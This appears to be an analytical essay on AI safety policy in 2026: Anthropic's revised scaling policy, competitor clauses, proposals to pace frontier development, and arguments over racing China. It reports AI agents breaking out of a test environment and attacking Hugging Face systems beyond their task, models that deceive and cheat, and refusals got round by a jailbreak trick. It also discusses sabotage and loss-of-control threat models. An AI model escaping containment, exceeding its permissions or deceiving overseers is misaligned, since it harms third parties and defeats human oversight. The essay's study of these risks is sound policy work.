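Anthropic removed the commitment to pause in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) explained that the old policy had relied on clear warning signs, which had not appeared. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing them did not show that the risk was high, and longer laboratory studies were also inconclusive. By the time researchers finished one, more powerful models were available.

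Anthropic had also hoped that governments would act as the dangers became clearer, but American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. The later safety levels might require protections that no company could build alone. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research institute, which found that security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

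The *Responsible Scaling Policy* of February 2026 replaced the old commitment with two lists, one of Anthropic's own plans and one of its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote that it could not "commit to following" the recommendations on its own. The table gives the main points of both lists in version 3.4.

| What AI systems can do | Anthropic's own plan | What it recommends for every frontier developer |
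| --- | --- | --- |
| Help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as its existing ASL-3 ones | Make a strong argument that misuse or theft of the model will not make catastrophe significantly more likely |
| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Apply ASL-3 protections to more uses and advise policymakers on detection and response | Make the same argument even for attackers with ample money and staff |
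| Carry out sabotage that could lead to a global catastrophe | Report on the systems' abilities and behaviour, how staff monitor them and the level of risk | Make a strong argument that the systems will not do so |
| Automate AI research, or dramatically speed it up | Pursue ambitious security projects, record all critical development work, test alignment and publish reports with outside review | Make a strong argument that covers state-backed attackers, malicious insiders and AI systems with dangerous goals |

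Anthropic did not lower its existing protections. It expects to meet its recommendations for the industry on known weapons and on sabotage, though it gives no guarantee. The largest gap between its commitments and its recommendations is in automated AI research, where it promises a programme of work but recommends that the industry prove a result.

The new policy also requires a public report on risk every three to six months. If the danger from the industry's systems is high and Anthropic decides to go ahead partly because rivals' systems pose similar dangers anyway, it must explain how its safeguards compare with theirs and what it has done to encourage regulation. When this reasoning plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that helps oversee the company, must both approve the report.

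Anthropic can still pause whenever it chooses, and in April 2026 it added a sentence to make this clear. It now writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even when the policy doesn't require a pause.

### The promises that depend on rivals

A few promises to delay remain in an appendix on competitors. They are competitor clauses, terms that make a safeguard depend on what rival developers do. Anthropic describes three situations:

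| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
| --- | --- |
| It has built a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay development and deployment as needed until it has one or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed these competitors' overall reduction of risk, as far as it can tell, and to delay development and deployment as needed until it can |
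| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying anything |

A model counts as "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress has become about twice as fast, plausibly because of automated AI research, and seems likely to accelerate further.

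None of these clauses requires a delay when a close rival has weak safeguards, or when Anthropic cannot tell how good a rival's safeguards are. Yet competition puts the most pressure on a developer in these situations. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to know whether a clause applies.

### The case for dropping the promise

Holden Karnofsky worked with METR on the original idea for these policies and later led the writing of Anthropic's version 3.0. He argues that the policies were meant to make companies work harder on safeguards, give regulators practices they could later require, and build agreement about the risks, and that a unilateral pause was never a main goal. He credits the old policy with improvements, including better defences against attempts to trick models into helping with chemical or biological weapons.

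Karnofsky writes that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the thresholds after ASL-3 within two years. He thought the company could not protect its models from state-backed hackers by then unless it paused development, perhaps for years, or accepted restrictions that would slow it about as much. Staff had worked urgently towards the ASL-3 protections because these seemed achievable, but they lacked that focus when preparing for the next level.

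Karnofsky also doubts that a lone pause would persuade anyone. A company may be unable to show that its models are safe long before it can convince others that they are dangerous. He expects that a company that stopped during that period would look "deluded and over-alarmist" and that its rivals would find it easier to raise money and hire staff. He thinks a company near the front is more credible when it calls for everyone to slow down, because nobody can dismiss the proposal as an excuse for falling behind. He accepts that stopping alone might be right in some future circumstances, but does not think he could define them well enough in advance to make a binding promise.

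Critics object to how Anthropic treated people who had relied on the promise. One commenter on Karnofsky's post recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. The commenter called the new version a meaningful breach of a promise, even though the text had always allowed revisions. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the commitments Anthropic abandoned include a promise not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving the impression that the commitment was binding.

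Williams and Freund first reacted rather negatively to version 3.0 but became more positive as they studied it. They think Anthropic had three choices. It could keep its promise and fall behind if it had to pause. It could keep the promise and use the exception, which would give it a reason to argue that its own models added little danger. Or it could drop the promise openly and publish more about its risks. They prefer the third choice, partly because they already doubted that Anthropic would have paused.

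They also point to a weakness in the old policy that had little to do with rivals. Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had passed a threshold, because it might then have to pay for very costly safeguards or stop work. Karnofsky says he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track, though he does not think the company made unreasonable decisions.

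Two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic made a decision that left a lot of room for this pressure to have an effect. It concluded that its Claude Opus 4.6 model could not fully automate the work of a junior researcher, and so had not passed the threshold for that ability. But according to Anthropic's policy updates (2026), the ability was becoming harder to rule out with confidence, and doing so required more subjective judgement than the company would have liked. The conclusion may have been correct, but a company is a poor judge of a close case when it would lose heavily by reaching the opposite conclusion.

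Version 3.0 weakens this incentive without removing it. A highly capable model can still trigger an outside review, or a delay if Anthropic is in the lead. Anthropic also still has a reason to describe its contribution to the danger as small, because this can help justify going ahead. The board and the trust are supposed to guard against that, but they depend largely on the company for information.

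Williams and Freund also worry that the public has lost a clear warning. Journalists and regulators would notice if a company broke a promise to pause, but a report that admits to high risk and explains why the company is going ahead will probably cause less alarm. Eleven other companies have adopted similar frameworks, and some could weaken their promises as Anthropic did without matching its fuller reporting on risk. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have made promises that don't depend on rivals, such as assigning a minimum number of staff to its safety goals or requiring board approval before it releases models above a certain capability. A developer could keep these promises alone without falling far behind, so the difficulty of holding back alone does not explain why Anthropic left them out.

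### Competitor clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI revised its safety framework in April 2025. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to this line. OpenAI also said it would publicly acknowledge any such adjustment and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

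Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 was closer to the approach Anthropic later took. The company recommended some safeguards for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted them too.

These clauses differ in where a company starts. OpenAI starts from a strong requirement and may lower it if a rival is careless, much as Anthropic could under its 2025 policy. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic now starts from a lower level and promises to do more only if its rivals do or if it has a clear lead. A company has to announce that it is lowering a requirement, but it can stay silent about not raising one, which makes the second choice harder for outsiders to criticise.

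OpenAI's clause may not last. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI also found early signs that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the highest danger level for cyberattacks in OpenAI's framework. On 18 August the company said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

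OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the company's reasons, which concern the dangers of training and testing models inside the company. It does not mention the competitor clause. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* shows that the company was still applying the existing framework on 1 September, when it confirmed that Astra had reached the highest level. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document the safety of large training runs before continuing them, and said the company was still working on a framework for this.

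### Pacing the frontier

If no company can safely hold back alone, companies that want to slow down need a way to do it together. In July 2026, AI company employees asked the US government for help with this in a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capability, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up.

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), took up the idea in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He writes that two things changed his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which a group of AI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a more capable group with similar faults could take over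 much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Amodei saw little sense in a pause in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study these problems directly. He thinks an extra year or two of this work could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure.

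His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

- Each frontier developer lets embedded evaluators from outside check its safety practices and report incidents.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

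Anthropic committed to the first step on its own and asked governments to require it of other companies. This step lets outsiders see whether a company is keeping its promises, which rivals would need to know before relying on an agreement, but it doesn't slow anything down by itself. The other two steps limit speed, and they depend on other companies and governments. Amodei's plan therefore keeps the reasoning of version 3.0 but adds a proposal for getting everyone to act.

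OpenAI has since moved in the same direction. In October 2026, its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* supported pacing through joint action by developers and new incentives from government, and promised detailed proposals soon. In November the company began its first embedded assessments by outside organisations.

### Two games

Whether such an agreement could hold depends on what a developer gets by continuing while its rival pauses. Suppose two developers must each decide whether to pause or continue, and each gets 3 if both pause, 1 if both continue, and 0 if it pauses alone.

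| Developer's choice | Payoff if the rival pauses | Payoff if the rival continues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pause | 3 | 0 |
| Continue, if continuing alone pays 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Continue, if continuing alone pays 2 | 2 | 1 |

If a developer that continues alone gets 4, each developer does better by continuing, whatever the other does. Both therefore continue and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Trust does not solve it, because a developer that is certain its rival will pause still does better by continuing, which gets it 4 instead of 3.

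If continuing alone has a payoff of 2, a developer that expects its rival to pause does better by pausing too. Neither then has a reason to break the agreement. But if each expects the other to continue, both will continue, and that outcome is also stable. This game is called a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts.

In the stag hunt, a developer that thinks its rival will pause with probability p expects 3p from pausing and 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p from continuing, so pausing is better when p is above 1/2. With five rivals, any one of which could ruin the pause by continuing, the chance that all five pause must be above 1/2. If their decisions are independent, each must be at least 87% likely to pause. Several fairly trustworthy companies could therefore fail to agree on a pause, even if any two of them could keep such an agreement.

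Cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma can also become easier if the same developers face it repeatedly, because each can respond to a broken agreement by never pausing again. With these payoffs, both can keep pausing if they value the next round at least a third as much as the current one. The threat fails if one victory ends the race or if a developer can break the agreement in secret.

### Which game developers are in

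The leaders' public statements do not show whether the companies are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma, because a company in either would say that it wants everyone to pause. In a stag hunt it would say so because it would willingly join in, and in a prisoner's dilemma because it gains most when its rivals pause and it does not. Actions that a company would have less reason to take if it planned to cheat are better evidence. For example, letting outside evaluators watch its work makes it harder for a company to break an agreement secretly.

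The answer also depends on how dangerous the developers think their systems are. Suppose a developer would get 3 by pausing with its rival, and by continuing alone would get 4 if nothing went wrong and 0 if there were a disaster. Once it thinks the chance of disaster is above 25%, it expects less than 3 from continuing alone and would rather pause with its rival. A frightening incident can therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt without any new law or treaty. Amodei's reaction to the Hugging Face incident fits this pattern, although his essay cannot show what Anthropic would do if its rivals paused.

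Karnofsky rejects the prisoner's dilemma for a different reason. He thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would see another company's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. If such a company thinks the dangers are exaggerated, it may prefer everyone continuing to everyone pausing. It would then refuse an agreement even if it trusted every other signatory. Governments would have to force it to slow down, or someone would have to change its mind about the risk.

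There are probably AI companies in each of these positions. Anthropic and OpenAI have both publicly supported coordinated pacing, so the two may be close to a stag hunt. But an agreement between them would achieve little if a company just behind them kept going and could catch up.

### Whether clauses about rivals could cause a stop

Suppose three developers are close to building highly capable models, and each has adopted Anthropic's competitor clauses. None is clearly in the lead, and none can yet make a strong argument that its systems are safe. No clause requires any of them to delay, so all three can continue, even if each would stop if the others did.

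Suppose that one of them builds much better safeguards and publishes convincing evidence that they work. The second developer still doesn't have to delay, because the clause applies only when *every* relevant competitor has strong safeguards, and the third does not. The last company has to match the others or stop only after both of them have acted. With six companies, five would have to act first. These clauses can therefore make a reluctant company more careful only once the rest of the industry already is.

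The clause about being in the lead is more useful here, because it can require a delay before any rival has acted. But if rivals keep working, the delay shrinks the lead that triggered it. A company four months ahead may then be free to resume in less than four months, whether or not it has solved the safety problem. The leading American companies are rarely more than four months apart.

OpenAI's clause only allows the company to relax its requirements, so it cannot bring about a halt. The promise to remain safer than the careless rival limits the damage, but the standard is very low if that rival is very careless.

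Clauses like these work best for cheap safeguards. Anthropic has promised to try to match a rival's better safeguard if it can do so at a similar cost, and such promises could help a useful filter or monitoring tool spread through the industry. A long pause is expensive, and its cost depends heavily on whether rivals pause too. Companies can still choose to pause without a clause that requires it, and both Anthropic and OpenAI slowed some of their training in 2026. A competitor clause would require them to slow down only after somebody had shown that their rivals were being careful.

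## The argument that staying ahead protects human control

Many people who take the dangers of AI seriously still want their own country to build it first. In the United States, they usually fear that China will take the lead if American companies slow down. They also think a lead gives a careful developer time to verify and correct its systems, or to refuse to deploy them, without letting a less careful rival overtake it.

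The argument has four premises:

- Whoever leads in AI may gain strategic dominance, a lead large enough to let its holder impose its will on rivals.
- A rival will keep going even if the leader stops.
- The rival's dominance would be worse than the leader's.
- The leader can, and will, spend part of its lead on safety.

The premise that the leading developer will use its lead to take more care is the only one that connects being ahead with human control. Someone who rejects it but accepts the other premises still has a reason to race, but can't conclude from them that the winner will be careful.

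### Who makes the argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential version of the argument in his 2024 essay series, *Situational Awareness*. He thought it plausible that AI systems could do an AI researcher's job by 2027, and that hundreds of millions of copies could then make a decade of progress in methods in a year or less. He expected this to lead to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), which would give its owner an overwhelming military advantage. He wanted the United States to be one or two years ahead of China rather than one or two months, so that it could give up some of its lead to make its systems safe. But he warned that American companies guarded their secrets so badly that China might steal them and catch up.

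Anthropic holds a similar view. Amodei (2025) urged the incoming Trump administration to establish a "historic advantage" in AI, partly through strong export controls. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) argues that democracies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China. The company expects a close race to push companies to release models without prudent testing and to make governments reluctant to regulate. It thinks a comfortable lead would ease both pressures and make China more willing to cooperate on safety.

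In September, Amodei called for pacing but argued that any slowdown should be "limited by the lead" American companies have over authoritarian regimes, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party (quoted in Shultz, 2026, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*). If the companies slowed by more than that, he wrote, Chinese projects would pull ahead.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent shares Amodei's fear but has allowed less room for slowing down. *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (Seth, 2026) reports that he called China getting ahead America's biggest AI risk in June. In September, Axios quoted him as saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that if China pulled ahead, "nothing else matters". His statement seems to rule out giving up any of the US lead for a pause, whereas Amodei treats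 the lead as something the United States can partly give up.

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar and still an adviser, responded to the pacing proposals that month by telling the companies to slow down voluntarily and stop asking for anything in return (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He wanted product liability, not a system of government approval, to discipline them. He said in an interview that the fears about AI were "becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). His position does not depend on the claim that America must never slow down. But a company that followed his advice would have to hold back alone, which Anthropic and OpenAI both say they cannot safely do for long.

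Others reject any slowdown. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argues that a country can win either by reaching superintelligence first or by owning the open-weight models that everyone else builds on. Leavy thinks China already leads in open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. He objects that Amodei's slowdown plan would hold America back in both contests.

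### What dominance would require

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the stricter idea of a decisive strategic advantage, which he defines as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that the level required depends on the period, because a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now. Dominating the world may also be much harder than destroying it, since the winner might have to be safe from every existing and future attack. A country that an enemy could still destroy with nuclear weapons would therefore lack a decisive strategic advantage, however good its software was.

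Even a monopoly on a powerful weapon may not be enough to dominate a rival. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but it did not dominate the Soviet Union. It chose not to attack, and it is hard to know whether an attack with the few bombs it had at first would have succeeded.

The most ambitious route to dominance is automated AI research, because each generation of systems could build the next one faster. Anthropic expects an advantage in computing power to grow, because more computers let a developer run more experiments, find better methods and get more from each computer. Amodei told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, to imagine a new country of 10 million people, each as able as a Nobel Prize winner in any field. IFP, an American think tank, finds evidence of rapid progress towards fully automating AI research, but says researchers know less about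 how much full automation would speed up AI development. If experiments, chip supplies or electricity limit progress, more automated researchers may help only a little.

Cyber operations are a more immediate route to a decisive advantage. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into an attack without human help. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it against American infrastructure. But the same ability also helps defenders. With Mythos Preview, Mozilla fixed more security bugs in Firefox in one month than in all of 2025. An attacker with a better model therefore has to exploit each vulnerability before someone fixes it, and its advantage would be decisive only if it could stop the enemy from recovering or retaliating.

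A leader might also use AI to design and control weapons. In his 2025 article, Amodei expected AI to complete tasks that would take people months or years, such as designing new weapons. Anthropic argues that a government could put a better model for targeting or drone swarms into the field within weeks. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) replies that somebody would still have to obtain minerals, build factories, train engineers and move the equipment to the battlefield. China could build more drones even with a weaker model.

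Anthropic's version of the argument does not require a decisive strategic advantage. In *2028*, the company warns that the word "race" can wrongly suggest a finish line, and it expects a continuing contest instead. A continuing contest makes a Chinese lead easier to imagine, but it also makes a short American slowdown less dangerous, because the United States could catch up if it fell behind. Bessent's claim that nothing else would matter fits better with a single decisive victory than with a continuing contest.

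### Whether a rival would keep going

China has strong reasons to continue developing AI. Its government has spent tens of billions of dollars on AI and chips, and its military strategists hope that AI will help them catch up with the United States. If American companies simply stopped, Chinese companies could catch up and win their customers. Bessent may well be right that China wouldn't pause in response.

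This does not show what China would do if both countries agreed to pause. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* points out that most supporters of a pause want a mutual one. Even Pause AI, which it considers the most extreme campaign group, mainly asks for an international treaty that China would also have to sign. Such a treaty would depend on verifying compliance, but the objection that "the Chinese won't pause" applies to a unilateral pause, which few people propose.

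The two governments have agreed on some smaller measures. *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October Bessent said the United States would propose an AI incident warning system with China and told AI companies to own their risks. In November he said the two sides had agreed to set up a direct channel to alert each other to serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and "for keeping human judgment firmly in command". *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump agreed on the alert system with President Xi in September but was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership. These measures show some shared interest in avoiding accidents, but none limits how fast either country develops AI.

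China's speed also depends partly on America's. Chinese companies train some of their models on the outputs of American ones, a method called distillation. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slower US progress would leave Chinese companies with less capable models to copy. *America First*, a newsletter article, makes a similar case about foreign open-weight models but calls it speculation.

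How long the United States could slow down without losing its lead depends on how much its delay would also slow China. A three-month lead would disappear after three months of American delay if China's speed did not depend on America's, but after six if each month of American delay also delayed China by half a month. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much an American delay would slow China.

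### Whether a rival's dominance would be worse

Anthropic fears Chinese dominance mainly for political reasons. Authoritarian governments have always needed people to watch and punish others, and some of these enforcers may refuse. If AI systems did this work, a government could repress its citizens on a much larger scale and with less fear of disobedience. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric data and communications surveillance. Such dominance could be irreversible if it removed the usual ways regimes fall.

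Anthropic also thinks Chinese developers are less careful. It reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese companies had published any safety evaluation results by 2025. In a US government test, DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around refusals, compared with 8% for American models. These results are good evidence of weaker protection against misuse. They are weaker evidence about the risk of losing control of an AI system, because a model that refuses malicious requests can still pursue goals its developer did not intend.

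Shultz objects that Amodei implies, without evidence, that people in China are unconcerned about alignment. He cites OpenAI's recent incidents as a sign that American companies have not solved alignment either, and notes that the United States is already using AI in war. Americans who trust their own institutions may accept the risks of American dominance more easily than people in countries that neither the United States nor China consults.

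Even someone who thinks Chinese dominance would be much worse has to compare it with losing control. Suppose that slowing down would cut the chance of losing control from 20% to 12%, but raise the chance of Chinese dominance from 5% to 20%. The first risk would fall by 8 percentage points and the second would rise by 15, so slowing down would be the better choice if Chinese dominance were less than 8/15, or about 53%, as bad as losing control. These numbers are invented, and people who disagree about pacing may disagree about any of them. Someone who expects loss of control to mean human extinction will usually accept a larger risk of Chinese dominance than someone who expects a serious but recoverable accident.

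### How large the lead is

Recent estimates suggest that America leads by a few months in AI models and by much more in computing power. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that computing power is America's real advantage.

| What is compared | Date | American lead over China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability of the leading models (Anthropic) | May 2026 | At least several months |
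| AI research and development (Parrack) | October 2026 | A few months |
| Total AI computing power (Parrack) | October 2026 | About 9 to 1 |
| Total AI computing power if America tightened its restrictions (a study that Anthropic cites) | May 2026 | About 11 to 1 |

Anthropic calls estimates of the gap in models "necessarily uncertain". Comparisons of public models also leave out unreleased ones. In September, for instance, OpenAI revealed that it had a model more powerful than Astra, its latest release.

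Computing power is harder to copy than a model. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, said that the United States and China compete over energy, talent and computing power, and that China meaningfully lags only in computing power. Anthropic's *2028* cites an estimate that Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as the American chip company Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. But Chinese companies can use smuggled chips or rent computers abroad, so counting the machines in China understates what they can use.

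A lead in models is easier to lose. In September Bessent told Congress that Chinese firms distil American closed models (Revell, 2026, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*). Anthropic accuses Chinese developers of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to do this. Parrack argues that the American lead is "functionally illusory" if China can copy models or steal their weights and research secrets overnight. A pause that gave companies time to improve their security could therefore protect the lead even while slowing their research.

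### What a gap in months is worth

A lead measured in months is the time since the leader reached the follower's present capability, and how much their systems differ depends on how fast AI is advancing. If it advances quickly, a developer three months behind may lack abilities that the leader already uses every day.

The table gives three cases for a leader that starts three months ahead. It measures the capability gap by how long it would have taken to close at the original speed of progress.

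| What happens | Gap in time | Difference in capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both continue at the original speed | 3 months | 3 months of progress |
| Both become four times as fast on the same day | About 3 weeks | 3 months of progress |
| Each becomes four times as fast when it reaches the same capability | 3 months | 12 months of progress |

If both developers speed up on the same day, as could happen if they started using the same new research tool, the follower needs only about three weeks to reach the leader's current position. In the last case, which is closer to what Aschenbrenner expected, the leader automates its research three months before the follower does, and in that time makes progress that would have taken a year at the old speed. Once the follower automates too, it is still three months behind, but three months is now a much larger difference in capability.

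Bostrom expected the leading project to have a better chance of gaining a decisive advantage if the rise to superintelligence took days or weeks rather than years. During a slow rise, several projects could advance together. A three-month lead would matter a great deal if a developer could turn it into dominance in two months, but very little if doing so took five years.

Acceleration also means that a developer forgoes more progress by pausing. At four times the original speed, a one-month pause forgoes as much progress as developers used to make in four months. AI systems may help safety researchers work faster too, but people still need time to read results and decide whom to believe. A developer could therefore become less willing to pause just when its staff have the most to check.

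### Whether a leader would spend its lead

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leading developer took more precautions when its lead was larger, because it bore the full risk of disaster and gained nothing from winning by more than it needed to. A real company earns money by moving faster and does not bear all the harm it causes, so it may instead use a larger lead to increase its profits.

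Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run but continued the rest of its research. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks the model behind this estimate slightly underestimates the effect.

Anthropic also decided, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. In his second essay, Amodei proposes a longer wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for every frontier developer. Lifland's projections compare these waits, assuming that developers keep using them as AI research accelerates:

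| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These estimates are uncertain and come from a group that favours a much longer slowdown. If they are roughly right, the longer wait could use up most or all of a three-month lead, unless the wait also slowed China. Lifland thinks making the risk very low would take many years, far longer than the American lead. He would pause AI research now to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed and China seemed determined to continue, he would resume as slowly as possible without letting China win.

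Parrack is more hopeful because he thinks the United States can give up some computing power instead of time. He estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much computing power as a Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research about 1.9 times as fast. To match the Chinese company's research speed at equal capability, it would need about 29% of its computing power (1 ÷ 3.5). It could use 57% and still move faster, leaving 43% for safety, security or serving customers.

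This calculation depends on the American company keeping its advantage. Parrack considers what would happen if China pooled its computing power while American companies could not, or if export controls failed. The plan also limits the computers used for research, but safety work often needs skilled people and time to observe how a system behaves, which spare computers cannot fully replace.

Some precautions would barely reduce the lead. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the safety rules campaigners currently want would affect the race with China by perhaps 1% or 2%, and compares this with a tenfold American advantage in computing power. Requiring a company to report its tests would slow it much less than requiring it to pause. Even if the argument for staying ahead is correct about long pauses, it gives little reason to oppose precautions that cause so little delay.

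The main American AI companies would have to slow down together to use up the United States' lead over China. If only Anthropic slows down, OpenAI and Google can keep going, so Anthropic loses ground to them while the United States may remain just as far ahead of China.

Karpf doubts that companies would hold themselves to such a plan. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) adds that bank supervisors, whom Amodei cites as a model for embedded evaluators, are effective because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator without that backing can report that a company has broken its promise but cannot make it stop.

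Anthropic promises to delay when it is clearly in the lead, but the promise lapses once the company no longer believes it is clearly ahead. In his second essay, Amodei writes that if Anthropic ever came to believe that it could not build AI safely, "we would stop". In both cases, the company judges its own position. A firmer commitment would specify in advance how much time or computing power the leader will give up, who measures the lead, and what penalty the leader faces if it keeps going.

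## The argument that a race for dominance defeats itself

Some critics of racing accept, for the sake of argument, that the first country to build superintelligence would dominate the others. They think this is a reason not to race. Rivals would want to attack such a system before it was ready. It might escape its makers' control, and if it didn't, the people who controlled it would have enormous power over their own country.

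Katzke and Futerman (2024) develop this argument step by step in *The Manhattan Trap*. The title refers to proposals for an American project, like the one that built the atomic bomb, to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match skilled people at most intellectual tasks. A commission that advises Congress on China recommended such a project in 2024.

### From dominance to danger

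Katzke and Futerman take two assumptions from people who want to race. One is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. The other is that states understand this and act rationally to survive.

Superintelligence would give a decisive advantage only if it increased military power very suddenly, because rivals could match or disrupt a gradual improvement. It would also have to overcome nuclear deterrence.

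If China believed that an American project was about to make its nuclear weapons useless, it would have a reason to attack American data centres and chip factories first. It might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons and hope that the war stayed limited. Katzke and Futerman see three ways the United States might avoid this danger, and each creates a problem for the case for racing:

- China might not realise what superintelligence could do. But then it wouldn't be racing to build it, and the United States would have no reason to race against it.
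- The United States might keep its project secret. But the project would need huge amounts of electricity, chips and staff, and even the Manhattan Project leaked secrets to the Soviet Union.
- China might hold back from attacking because it expected to win the race. But then the two countries would be so close that neither could spare time for safety.

Katzke and Futerman argue that people are more likely to lose control of superintelligence if the assumption about military advantage is true, though they take no position on how likely this is overall. A system that could defeat China's armed forces could probably defeat America's too. The sudden jump in ability would also leave researchers little time to verify and correct the system, and their methods might have worked only on much weaker systems.

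Even if the system obeyed its owners, it could threaten democracy in the country that built it. The company, project leader or security officials in charge would have the same advantage over other Americans that America had over China, which would make a coup much easier. Soldiers can refuse an illegal order, and Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligent system would likewise have to put moral or constitutional principles above its operators' instructions. If the project were fast and secret, the public would have little say in what those principles were.

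To get the victory it wanted, a country would have to avoid war, keep control of its AI system and preserve its own institutions. Even a moderate risk of failing at each could make overall failure likely. For example, if it had a 70% chance of each (an invented figure) and the three were independent, its chance of managing all of them would be 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%.

### How a race might go wrong

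*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) lists slightly different dangers: losing the race, starting a war and losing control of AI. It mentions the threat to democracy only briefly. Losing the race matters to this argument because an American decision to race could push China into a contest that China then wins.

Rendall and colleagues are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that a government would attack a rival's AI project. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until very late. It is also hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over research that looked harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might take that risk again if it saw a rival's AI improving itself rapidly.

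A race could also lead to war without anyone planning to attack an AI project. Automated weapons would leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. Governments cannot measure each other's AI as easily as they can count missiles, so both sides might expect to win. One side might also enter a confrontation unaware that a cyberattack had compromised its systems. An AI race would also raise the stakes in the existing dispute over Taiwan, because Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

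*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* brings together other people's research and contains no new data. Some of its evidence on loss of control is expert opinion, such as a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. It also cites investigations of the 2026 Hugging Face incident as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules. The paper draws on *The Manhattan Trap*, so its agreement with that paper is not independent confirmation.

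### When restraint serves a state's own interest

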